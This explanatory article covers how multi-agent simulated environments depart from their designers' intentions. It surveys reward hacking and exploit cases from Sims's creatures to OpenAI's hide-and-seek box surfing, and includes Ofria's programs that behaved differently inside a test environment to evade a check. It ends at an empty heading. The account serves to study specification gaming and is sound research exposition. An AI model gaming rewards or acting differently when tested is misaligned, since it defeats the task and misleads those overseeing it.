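# Designing simulated environments for multi-agent learning

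## What a simulated environment defines and how it departs from its designer's intention

A simulated environment for multi-agent learning is a computer program in which two or more artificial agents act, observe the results and learn by trial and error. Researchers have built them around board games, video games such as StarCraft II, simple robot bodies in a physics simulator and, lately, shared computer workspaces for teams of language models. Simulation is inexpensive and often runs faster than real time, so an agent can get far more practice than it could in the physical world. But the program has to stand in for that world, and learning agents make use of anything it permits, including things its designers neither planned nor knew about. Having several learners in the same program makes this problem worse, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

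### Agents, rewards and learning

An agent is whatever chooses the actions of one player. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, usually a neural network that maps the agent's observations to a probability for each available action. After every step, the program also gives the agent a number called the reward. In a game of tag, the chaser might receive 1 for touching a runner and 0 on every other step.

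Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. At first, the chaser's policy picks moves more or less at random. The program plays one game from start to finish (an episode) and logs the chaser's observations, actions and rewards. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the moves that preceded a touch slightly more probable, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Everything the agent learns about the rules of tag comes from its observations and rewards, so a rule that exists only in the designer's head has no effect on it.

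A chaser trained against a scripted runner learns to beat that script and then stops improving. In self-play, agents train against current or past copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two hide-and-seek teams this way, reasoning that self-play always provides opponents of an appropriate level.

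### The game as a mathematical object

The usual formal description of such a program is a partially observable stochastic game. "Stochastic" means that chance may affect what happens next, and "partially observable" means that a player might not see everything. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a software library for multi-agent environments, defines the game by the parts below.

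| Part | Symbol | In a game of tag |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1, …, N | The chaser and the runners |
| States | S, starting from s₀ | Every possible arrangement of positions, speeds and who is "it" |
| Actions | Aᵢ | Step in one of four directions, or stand still |
| Transitions | P | How the present arrangement and everybody's moves lead to the next arrangement, collisions included |
| Observations | Ωᵢ and Oᵢ | What player i can see, for instance nothing behind a wall |
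| Rewards | Rᵢ | 1 to the chaser and −1 to the runner at a touch |

At each step, in state s, every agent i receives an observation and all agents pick their actions aᵢ simultaneously. The program draws the next state s′ with probability P(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′) and gives agent i the reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′). Agent i's policy gives the probability of each action given its own past observations and actions, and training pushes that policy towards the highest expected total reward, given how the others play. The game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss.

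The definition requires that, for every state and every combination of actions, the probabilities of the next states add up to one, so the transition function specifies what can happen next in every case. The rules of playground tag can leave cases open for children to settle by arguing, but a program does something in every case, including those its designer never thought about.

### Intended game and implemented game

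The intended game is the rules, physics and goals the designer has in mind, while the implemented game is the rules, physics and rewards the code produces. An affordance is something an environment lets an agent do, whether or not anyone planned it. Opening a door is an affordance, and so is walking through a closed one if the collision code has a gap. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through an affordance the designer did not intend. The agent interacts only with the implemented game, so it cannot tell a planned affordance from an accidental one.

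The two games can differ in any row of the table. A physics simulator advances time in small steps and checks for contact between objects at each one, so a fast enough ball can be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next without the program registering a collision. The action interface, which defines what an agent may do and how the program carries it out, is just as easy to get slightly wrong. In the hide-and-seek game of Baker and colleagues, the movement action applied a force to an agent whether or not it stood on the ground, so seekers learned to ride across the arena on top of boxes they were holding.

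The designer also chooses what agents observe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the environment determines what each observation contains, which may or may not include the other players' actions. A poor choice can make a sensible reward fail. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built them, most of them told by those researchers themselves. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises occur. In one account, an agent learned to play the video game Pokémon Red. Its programmer rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, hoping that it would explore. Instead, it stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new screens. This worked only because the agent observed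 raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would have found nothing new in them, though Dharna and colleagues suspect it might have found another endless source of novelty.

The order of moves can also depart from the designer's intention. In the formal game everyone acts at once, but ordinary code updates one agent at a time. Terry and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who both see an empty square and step towards it. Alice gets the square because she comes first in the program's list. By the time the program carries out Bob's move, the observation he based it on is out of date. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the internal order of processing, which is not part of the intended rules. Any moderately complex environment has many such ties to settle, and if the designer misses one, the agents will learn its quirk. In Cleanup,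 a popular river-cleaning game, swapping the labels of two agents changed how much of the river they cleaned, and the error had gone unnoticed for years.

As a remedy, Terry and colleagues propose their own library's format, in which agents act strictly in turn and receive new observations between turns. They also prove that every game in this format has an equivalent stochastic game, and vice versa. The older stochastic game model could therefore already describe these environments correctly, and the case for the new format is that it forces the programmer to consider the order of events.

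Boundaries and episode endings tend to enforce rules that the designer never stated. Early builds of the hide-and-seek arena had no outer edge, so hiders ran away endlessly. Programs that train a simulated humanoid to walk usually end the episode when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time on a robot that has fallen over. Batra and colleagues, whose account also appears in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, removed that cut-off and had a search algorithm find as many different gaits as it could, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value of zero for both feet was impossible, but the robot fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor. The robot was meant to walk upright, but only the cut-off had enforced this.

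Rewards differ from designers' intentions partly because designers often cannot usefully reward the outcome they want. In NetHack, an old dungeon game, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back up. Learning agents achieve this so rarely that they cannot learn from a reward for it alone. Researchers commonly reward game score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance killing monsters.

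### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Reward hacking is earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Dharna and colleagues divide it into two broad kinds. In the first, the agent follows the environment's rules, but a faulty reward function rewards something the designer did not value, so the designer needs a new one. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or missing constraint lets the agent bypass the task, so the environment needs repair. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task.

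The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

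The loop depended on both the reward and the environment. It needed points for targets, targets that reappeared, and a lagoon wide enough to turn in. Points for targets are a fair way to draw a boat along a course if each target gives points only once, and reappearing targets do no harm if the reward is for distance covered. A designer could therefore prevent the loop by changing either the reward or the environment. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon. This is a judgement, since the OpenAI post reports no race on an altered track, but the arithmetic of the score supports it.

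If either repair works, the label depends on which one the designers chose. In one case from the collection, StarCraft agents ran out of the zone where the learning code controlled them, and the game's built-in opponent program took over their fighting. The designers changed the boundary, so the case counts as an environment flaw; Dharna and colleagues say that a penalty would have put it under rewards. The distinction still matters in practice because a wall removes the option, while a penalty leaves it available, and an agent will take it if a later opponent or change to the game makes it worth the penalty.

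### One move in a corridor

A small game shows how an error can arise only from the interaction between agents. An evader stands in cell 1, at the dead end of a corridor, and a pursuer stands in cell 2, next to it. Each has one move left, and they move at the same time. The pursuer can advance into cell 1, wait, or retreat, though retreating never catches the evader. The evader can stay or move into cell 2. In the intended game, they cannot pass through each other, so swapping cells counts as capture. Suppose the code checks only whether they end in the same cell.

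| Pursuer | Evader | Where they end | Intended game | Code as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | Stays | Both in cell 1 | Capture | Capture |
| Advances | Steps out | Places exchanged | Capture | No capture |
| Waits | Stays | No change | No capture | No capture |
| Waits | Steps out | Both in cell 2 | Capture | Capture |

In the intended game, the pursuer wins by advancing, whatever the evader does. In the code as written, the pursuer wins only if it advances when the evader stays or waits when the evader steps out. If the pursuer advances with probability p, its chance of capture is p when the evader stays and 1 − p when the evader steps out. The evader will choose the move with the lower chance of capture, so the pursuer does best with p = 1/2. By the same reasoning, the evader should stay or step out with equal probability. The one missing comparison in the code therefore lowers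 the capture probability from 1 to 1/2 at equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its policy.

Tests with a single moving agent don't reveal this error, because it occurs only when two moving agents cross in the same step. When tested alone, the pursuer and the evader each walk up the corridor and stop at the wall. With a motionless dummy in the dead end, the pursuer advances and the program correctly reports a capture.

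Win rates over long games would hardly show it either. Let vₙ be the capture probability from the same position with n moves left, in a corridor long enough that an evader that slips past can keep running. If the pursuer waits and the evader stays, the position repeats with one move fewer. The pursuer's best p makes the evader indifferent, so p + (1 − p)vₙ₋₁ = 1 − p, which gives vₙ = 1/(2 − vₙ₋₁). Starting from v₀ = 0, the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and in general n/(n + 1). With 240 moves left, the pursuer wins more than 99 per cent of the time, so the game will seem to work properly to a designer who looks only at results.

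A designer who converts a turn-based pursuit game to simultaneous moves needs a new rule for when the pursuer and evader swap places, which is easy to overlook. In the turn-based game they cannot swap, because the pursuer captures the evader by stepping onto its cell. In *Simultaneously Moving Cops and Robbers*, Konstantinidis and Kehagias (2015) studied pursuit on networks of points when both sides move at once. They had to add a rule that swapping counts as capture, and they remark that the turn-based game has no equivalent. With this rule, they calculated that a pursuer next to a cornered evader on a path of five points needs exactly one move. Researchers who plan routes for groups of robots distinguish between sharing a location and swapping. Under the definitions in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), forbidding two agents to share a location does not forbid them to swap.

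The correct repair is to compare both agents' starting cells with both their finishing cells. Checking for capture after each agent's individual move is quicker to implement and also catches the exchange, but it can report captures that the intended game does not contain. Suppose the pursuer is directly behind the evader in an open corridor and both step forward. If the program moves the pursuer first, the pursuer lands on a cell that the evader has not yet left, and the code reports a capture. This replaces an error that favoured the evader with one that favours the pursuer. Bodies with real shapes need further checks. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) also tests for overlap at the midpoint of each move, and finer models of the robots' positions require more elaborate checking.

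Whether the missing comparison is a flaw in the environment or in the reward depends on which function it belongs to. Konstantinidis and Kehagias put capture in the transition function, where omitting the comparison would be a flaw in the environment. If a programmer put the same line in the function that computes the pursuer's reward, omitting it would be a flaw in the reward, though the agents would behave identically in that final move.

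### Why designers cannot list the behaviours in advance

Designers cannot check everything that agents could do in an environment, even with faster hardware, because there are too many possibilities. A hide-and-seek episode in the work of Baker and colleagues lasts 240 steps. In an episode of that length, four agents with five actions each (four directions and standing still) would have 5⁹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁷¹, possible joint action sequences. A computer that had played a billion episodes a second since the beginning of the universe would have got through fewer than 10²⁷.

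A flawless version of the same game has exactly as many possible sequences as a broken one, so the count is no evidence that exploits exist. Nearly all of the sequences are aimless wandering, and vast numbers of them differ only in ways that affect nothing, such as which of two distant agents turned left first. Some exploits are also easy to find. The corridor error takes one step to trigger, and a designer who thought of trying every pair of moves by two neighbouring agents would find it among 25 combinations. But there are too many sequences for designers to rule out exploits by checking every one. They have to choose where to look, and they choose with the intended game in mind.

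Training can run for so many episodes that agents find even very unlikely sequences of actions. Suppose an affordance requires ten particular actions in a row. An agent that picks among five actions at random will produce them about once in 9.8 million attempts. The seekers in hide-and-seek learned to ride boxes after 380 million episodes. At one attempt per episode, random choice would have produced the ten-action sequence about 39 times by then. Trained policies are far from random, so this gives only a sense of scale, and skills already learned can make a rare sequence much more likely.

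Training reinforces a behaviour discovered by chance only if it earns more reward, which in a game with opponents depends on what they do. In the faulty corridor, early in training, the pursuer advances about as often as it waits, so the evader gains nothing by stepping out rather than staying put. Then the pursuer learns that advancing catches evaders who stay. Once it advances 95 per cent of the time, stepping out escapes 95 per cent of the time and staying only 5 per cent. The loophole existed from the first episode, but it became worth using only as the pursuer improved. Against a scripted pursuer that kept advancing and waiting equally often, it would never have become useful. When evaders begin to slip past, the pursuer does better by waiting, so each side's progress creates a new problem for the other. A sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another in this way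 is called an autocurriculum.

Opponents can close an exploit as well as open one, if the environment gives them the means. The hiders eventually stopped the box riders by locking the boxes in place. But designers can't tell when this process has finished. Baker and colleagues had believed that the stage before box riding would be the last, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the experiment that its researchers had not known the environment supported some of the strategies their agents found.

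## Evolved creatures and early physics contests, 1994–2018

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, published a set of animated creatures that he had evolved with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. Each creature consisted of jointed blocks in a physics simulator, with a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. The algorithm produced both the blocks and the network. Some creatures swam, walked or jumped alone, and others competed one-on-one for a cube.

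### How Sims's creatures evolved

Sims usually began with 300 random genetic descriptions. The program built a creature from each one, simulated it for around ten seconds and gave it a fitness score based on a measure such as swimming speed. The best fifth survived, and altered copies and combinations of them replaced the rest. This cycle ran for 50 to 100 generations. Fitness serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning, but the individual creature doesn't learn, because its network never changes. Improvement comes only from which creatures reproduce.

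In the contests, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and competed for eight simulated seconds. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first scored 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂) and the second scored 2 minus the first's score. A creature that ended one unit from the cube with its opponent three units away got 1.5. The formula rewarded keeping the opponent away as well as getting close, and creatures evolved to do both. Some shoved their opponents, some covered the cube with their bodies, and the overall winner swept it aside with one arm and caught it with the other.

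Most runs had two populations that bred separately, with each creature facing the best member of the other population from the previous generation. In some runs the lead switched many times as each population evolved answers to the other's strategy, an early example of an autocurriculum. In others, one population found a good strategy quickly and the other never caught up.

Sims had to stop creatures from winning by toppling onto the cube. He made them start behind a slanting plane, which put taller bodies further back, and let them slump under gravity before the contest began. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts with Sims among its many co-authors, describes the same problem in his walking experiments. Fitness for walking was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the creatures became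 tall, rigid and prone to falling over. When a pole of height h falls over with its foot in place, its centre of mass moves sideways by h/2. That gives it an average speed of h/20 per second without any muscles, so taller poles score higher. Sims again let bodies settle before the program started measuring.

Toppling is physically possible, but other creatures gained speed from errors in the simulated physics. The Euler method, which Sims used at first, treats velocity and force as constant within each of the simulator's time steps. For a part that swings back and forth like a mass on a spring, this wrongly adds energy. If ω is the rate of swing in radians per second and Δt is the length of a step in seconds, every step multiplies the part's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)². With ωΔt = 0.01, the energy takes about 6,900 steps to double, but with ωΔt = 0.1 it takes only about 70. The formula leaves out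 the resistance of the simulated water, so it is only an illustration, but it fits what Sims saw. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very fast and moved through the water at impossible speeds.

The collision code had another error. When two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, the program threw the creature into the air, and selection for jumping favoured creatures that did this. Sims fixed both errors. The system he published uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when needed.

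### The collection of 2018

Lehman and colleagues gathered their accounts by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, the study of evolving programs and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 as "greatest hits" and made the contributors co-authors. The collection appeared in a journal in 2020. Until then, most of these stories had circulated only by word of mouth.

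Like the later collection by Dharna and colleagues, this one contains only surprising cases, so it gives little support to Lehman and colleagues' conclusion that surprise is common in digital evolution. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an exploit that nobody noticed would have looked like a good result and could not have been included. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises happen, but a survey would also depend on what people noticed and remembered. The collection is much better evidence of how exploits work than of how often they happen.

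Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, selecting them for speed. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the physics engine then pushed them upward. This gave the robots extra energy, so they vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Because a robot's body determined the accuracy of the physics, selection for speed favored bodies that were simulated inaccurately. The team increased the damping at ground contact, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

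In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer's number format and was sometimes recorded as zero. The scoring program rated zero force as ideal, since it implied no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

Fixing a measure could also create a new exploit. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, which favoured tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold, and he saw why only when he watched them. They were long poles with a heavy top that fell head first and swung their feet into the air. Scoring the height of whichever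 part was lowest at each moment would have prevented this, because a somersaulting pole always has some part on or near the ground.

Many later designers used existing physics engines instead of writing their own. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, re-implemented Sims's work and showed how to use off-the-shelf engines for it. This saves a great deal of effort, but designers inherit the engine's bugs. The developers of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots, used a commercial engine called Torque. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in Torque and carried them up and over the walls.

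In an environment with several agents, the agents' bodies and programs are also affordances for one another. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that searched for food and could signal with a blue light. When some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up at poison. In other experiments, robots lit up when they found food but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light.

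Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the main environment.

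### Walking without feet

Some surprises in the collection involved no error. In work published in 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They prepared a stock of gaits in simulation, describing each by the fraction of the time that each foot touched the ground. A search algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of these fractions. They assumed that it would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The scoring skipped the first few tenths of a second to measure the settled gait, so the start of the run did not count against the robot.

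A similar search by Batra and colleagues in 2024 produced the humanoid that slid on its hips once the torso-height cut-off was removed. In both cases, the designers assumed the body would stay upright. Lehman and colleagues count elbow-walking as a valid solution, and a robot with damaged feet might well need it, but Batra and colleagues wanted a humanoid that walked.

### The circuit that picked up radio signals

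In experiments with real hardware, the affordances include whatever else is in the room. Bird and Layzell reported an example in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. A genetic algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and Layzell's equipment tested every design as a physical circuit.

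The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles a second. After setting the switches, the equipment waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds. The whole measurement lasted 2 milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency. The score was

a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the readings, and k is a constant. The first bracket rewards a steady frequency and the second rewards one close to the target.

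Layzell included the amplitude term as a compromise. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so when he rewarded only oscillation in preliminary experiments, selection had nothing to favor. He therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was just noise. He anticipated one outside signal that could register as oscillation, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, so below 60 Hz a circuit scored only for amplitude.

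Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But when Layzell examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, some that had scored well were producing a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They had apparently become radio receivers. They amplified signals from nearby computers, and the output stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. A longer measurement would probably have revealed the fluctuation.

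Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some from earlier experiments used the oscilloscope as a connection to ground and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing transistors with nominally identical ones could shift the output frequency by 30 per cent. The successful oscillators did not oscillate when Layzell simulated them. This is the reverse of the usual reality gap, where behaviour learned in simulation fails in the real world.

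In stochastic-game terms, the state of this environment included the computers, the soldering iron and the measuring instruments, because all of them could affect what happened next. Layzell had excluded mains hum because he anticipated it, but nobody can list every such influence on a physical environment. Moving a piece of equipment can change the implemented game even if the code stays the same.

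Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced this result, since its programmer must specify in advance which stimuli can affect a sensor. This is convincing for radio waves, which do not exist in a simulator unless somebody programs them. But simulated agents can still exploit things their programmers did not know about, as Sims's twitching swimmers did when they used an energy source nobody had planned.

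### Wrestling, blocking and kicking

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) returned to one-on-one physical contests, but trained their agents with reinforcement learning and self-play instead of a genetic algorithm. The agents had fixed bodies, either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight. In the four contests, a win was generally worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000.

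| Contest | Aim | Special rules |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side first | Both get −1,000 if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent crosses, the other blocks it | A successful blocker gets 0 if it is not standing at the end |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Both get −1,000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball through a goal, or prevent it | A successful defender gets 500 extra for touching the ball and 500 for still standing; leaving the goal area ends the game and costs it 1,000 |

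A humanoid that moves at random falls over and almost never wins, so it cannot learn from these rewards alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary shaping reward at every step for basics such as standing up or moving towards the ball. The agent received αₜsₜ at each step t, where sₜ is the shaping reward, plus (1 − αₜ)R at the last step, where R is the result of the contest. The weight αₜ shrank to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, after which the agent was rewarded only for the result.

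To test whether removing the shaping reward mattered, they trained other agents with it throughout. The sumo wrestlers in this group only stood and moved to the centre of the ring, the defenders learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained with the temporary reward clearly beat them. The size of the rewards helps to explain the difference. A humanoid received 5 points for each step it stayed on its feet, before deductions, so standing for 200 steps was worth as much as winning.

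The agents that trained mainly on results learned to duck under a raised arm, to butt opponents with their heads and to feint before a kick. None of these moves was rewarded directly. Bansal and colleagues concluded that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment, and presented this as an advantage, since complex environments are hard to build. It also means that a designer cannot tell from a short list of rules how complex the behaviour will be.

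They varied the starting conditions to stop agents from relying on one arrangement. Kickers that always trained with the ball in the same place learned to kick it only from there. But when the positions of the ball and the agents varied widely from the beginning, the kickers did not learn to kick at all. Starting with little variation and gradually increasing it solved this problem.

Agents could also become too specialised in their opponents. Humanoid wrestlers that always trained against the latest version of their opponent won 25 per cent of their games against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that faced versions drawn from the more recent half of the training history won 63 per cent. Training several policies together and mixing the opponents helped the humanoids further but made little difference for the ants. Such a pool still contains only the kinds of opponent that training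 produces, and other researchers later trained opponents specifically to beat these same agents.

### From bugs to a general problem

For most of this period, researchers treated exploits as bugs to fix before the real experiment. Sims presents some of his creatures' tricks as "bloopers" on his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. Lehman and colleagues think researchers rarely published such cases because surprise is subjective, the exploits had little to do with the question under study, and papers usually report only the final, successful experiments.

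As early as 1994, Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. He called this an amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily a practical one. An overflow bug in Feldt's brake simulation led him to propose using evolution to test software. By 2016, when OpenAI described its boat that circled for points, safety researchers were already discussing reward hacking as a general problem for learning systems.

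Lehman and colleagues connected the two lines of work by offering their cases to AI safety researchers as concrete examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will produce. They also advised designers to look for ways an agent could exploit their design choices, and to watch its behaviour regularly instead of trusting its score. In their view, experience helps, but even seasoned researchers still get comical results when they first try a new simulation.

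## The hide-and-seek experiment of 2019

In September 2019 OpenAI announced that teams of simulated agents had learned to use tools by playing hide-and-seek against each other hundreds of millions of times. The agents learned to build forts and climb ramps because this helped them hide from or find the other team. Baker and colleagues, who ran the experiment, gave no reward for touching objects, whereas researchers in the earlier tool-use studies they cite had rewarded this directly.

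### The arena

Baker and colleagues built the arena in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. At the start of each episode, the program placed one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps among randomly generated rooms and fixed walls. At least three of the boxes were elongated, which made them useful for building.

The agents were spheres that could move, grab an object and lock an object in the same step. An agent moved by applying a force to itself in any horizontal direction and a torque to turn. Grabbing tied the closest object to the agent for as long as the action stayed on. Locking fixed an object in place, and only the agent's own team could then unlock it. Grabbing and locking worked only on objects in front of the agent and within a small radius. An agent observed the position and velocity of anything in its line of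 sight within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and 30 range sensors measured distances on every side.

Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the program held the seekers still and gave no rewards, so that the hiders could prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10.

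All the agents shared one policy network, but each acted on its own observations and memory. Training used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves a policy while limiting how much each update changes it. During training only, a second network with a full view of the arena estimated how much more reward each agent was likely to receive.

### Six stages of play

Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the training, each a response to the one before.

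| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
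| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box from a locked ramp to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the spare boxes before building | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also gives "almost 390 million" games for box surfing. The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in their paper, Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, about 20 million more than the sum of their stage-by-stage figures, and they do not explain the difference. The lower figure may mark when the behaviour first appeared and the higher one when it was well established.

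According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the team, but box surfing did. It appeared some 250 to 270 million episodes after ramp defence, about twice as many episodes as the agents had needed to reach ramp defence.

Surf defence only partly countered the exploit. The hiders' reward continued to fall after they discovered the defence, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider during the preparation phase, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. The defence's success therefore depended on the number of hiders and the length of the preparation phase, both of which the designers had chosen for other reasons.

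### How a seeker rides a box

Box surfing starts at the edge of the arena, where the hiders have locked the ramps. A seeker drags a box next to a ramp, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box and applies its ordinary movement force, which slides the box across the floor and carries the seeker to the fort, where it jumps inside.

On the ground, the movement force stands in for legs or wheels pushing against the floor. But the program applied the same force whether or not the agent was touching the floor. Suppose that the seeker has mass m, the box has mass M, the movement force is F and the coefficient of friction between box and floor is μ. While the seeker holds the box, the two move as one body with acceleration

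a = F/(m + M) − μg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The box slides whenever F is greater than μ(m + M)g. This leaves out turning and the details of how MuJoCo handles contact, but it shows why the ride works. A person standing on a box cannot travel like this, because any push on the box produces an equal push back on the person. The two forces cancel, and the best the person can do is to shuffle the box along in jerks. In the simulation, the force acted on the seeker from outside, with no reaction on the box.

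The rules for moving and grabbing cause no trouble on their own. An agent that can push itself in mid-air but isn't holding anything can only steer its jump, and an agent that holds a box while standing on the floor can only drag it. A designer who tested the two rules separately would have found that both worked as planned.

Until the hiders locked the ramps away, seekers could take a ramp straight to the fort, so they also had little reason to learn box surfing. Once the ramps were locked, seekers could still climb one, step onto an unlocked box beside it and ride the box to the fort.

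Baker and colleagues kept the movement rule and counted surfing as the fifth stage. Allowing movement only when an agent touches the floor would have prevented surfing, but it would also have stopped agents from climbing ramps. A narrower rule would switch off the force that moves an agent while it stands on an object it is holding.

Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Fort building and ramp use showed up clearly in these measurements, but box surfing produced only a slight increase in the movement of boxes after the preparation phase. Reward was not a reliable sign of new behaviour either. One team's gain was the other's loss, so a fall in the hiders' reward could mean that the seekers had found an exploit, or merely that they had become better at something they already did. For this reason, Baker and colleagues warn that reward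 is an insufficient measure in games with several learners.

### Bug, design flaw or tool use

Accounts differ on what box surfing was. Dharna and colleagues, in their 2026 collection, call it a bug in the physics simulator. They quote OpenAI's explanation that surfing is possible because of the agents' "actuation mechanism", but insert "in MuJoCo" after it, which makes the mechanism look like a property of the engine. OpenAI had encouraged this reading by saying in its Twitter announcement, which the technology news site The Sociable reproduced, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

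Baker and colleagues attribute surfing to the design of the environment. They list it among the environment's "small inaccuracies", separately from the exploitation of inaccurate physics. Their explanation is better than blaming the physics engine, MuJoCo, because the environment defined an action that pushes an agent through the air, and MuJoCo only computed the result. Seekers could also have surfed in another physics engine with the same action and the same way of grabbing, so reporting the problem to MuJoCo's developers would not have fixed it.

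Others saw box surfing as the kind of tool use the experiment was designed to find. Quanta Magazine described it as more innovative than anything the human programmers had imagined, and Baker told the magazine that it was unexpected but exciting. The magazine attributed the surprise to the fact that nothing explicitly prohibited climbing on boxes. But a real animal could also climb a box, so the strange part was that the agents could move the box while standing on it, which an animal could not do.

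Whether surfing counts as a success depends on the experiment's aim. If it was to see whether competing agents would find new uses for objects without any reward for doing so, surfing is as good an example as ramp use, and arguably a better one because nobody had thought of it. But Baker and colleagues also claimed that competition produced "physically grounded" and "human-relevant" behaviour. Ramps and forts support that claim, since a real robot could use them for the same purposes, but surfing doesn't because it relies on a force that no real body has.

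Two of the six stages in the experiment's best-known result, surfing and the defence against it, exist only because of the movement rule. Without the rule there would probably have been four stages, ending where the designers had expected. Baker and colleagues take the six stages of strategy and counter-strategy as a sign that self-play in sufficiently complex environments could lead to open-ended growth in complexity. They acknowledge that this arena's strategies are limited and will probably not go beyond the six stages.

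### Escapes, lost ramps and launches

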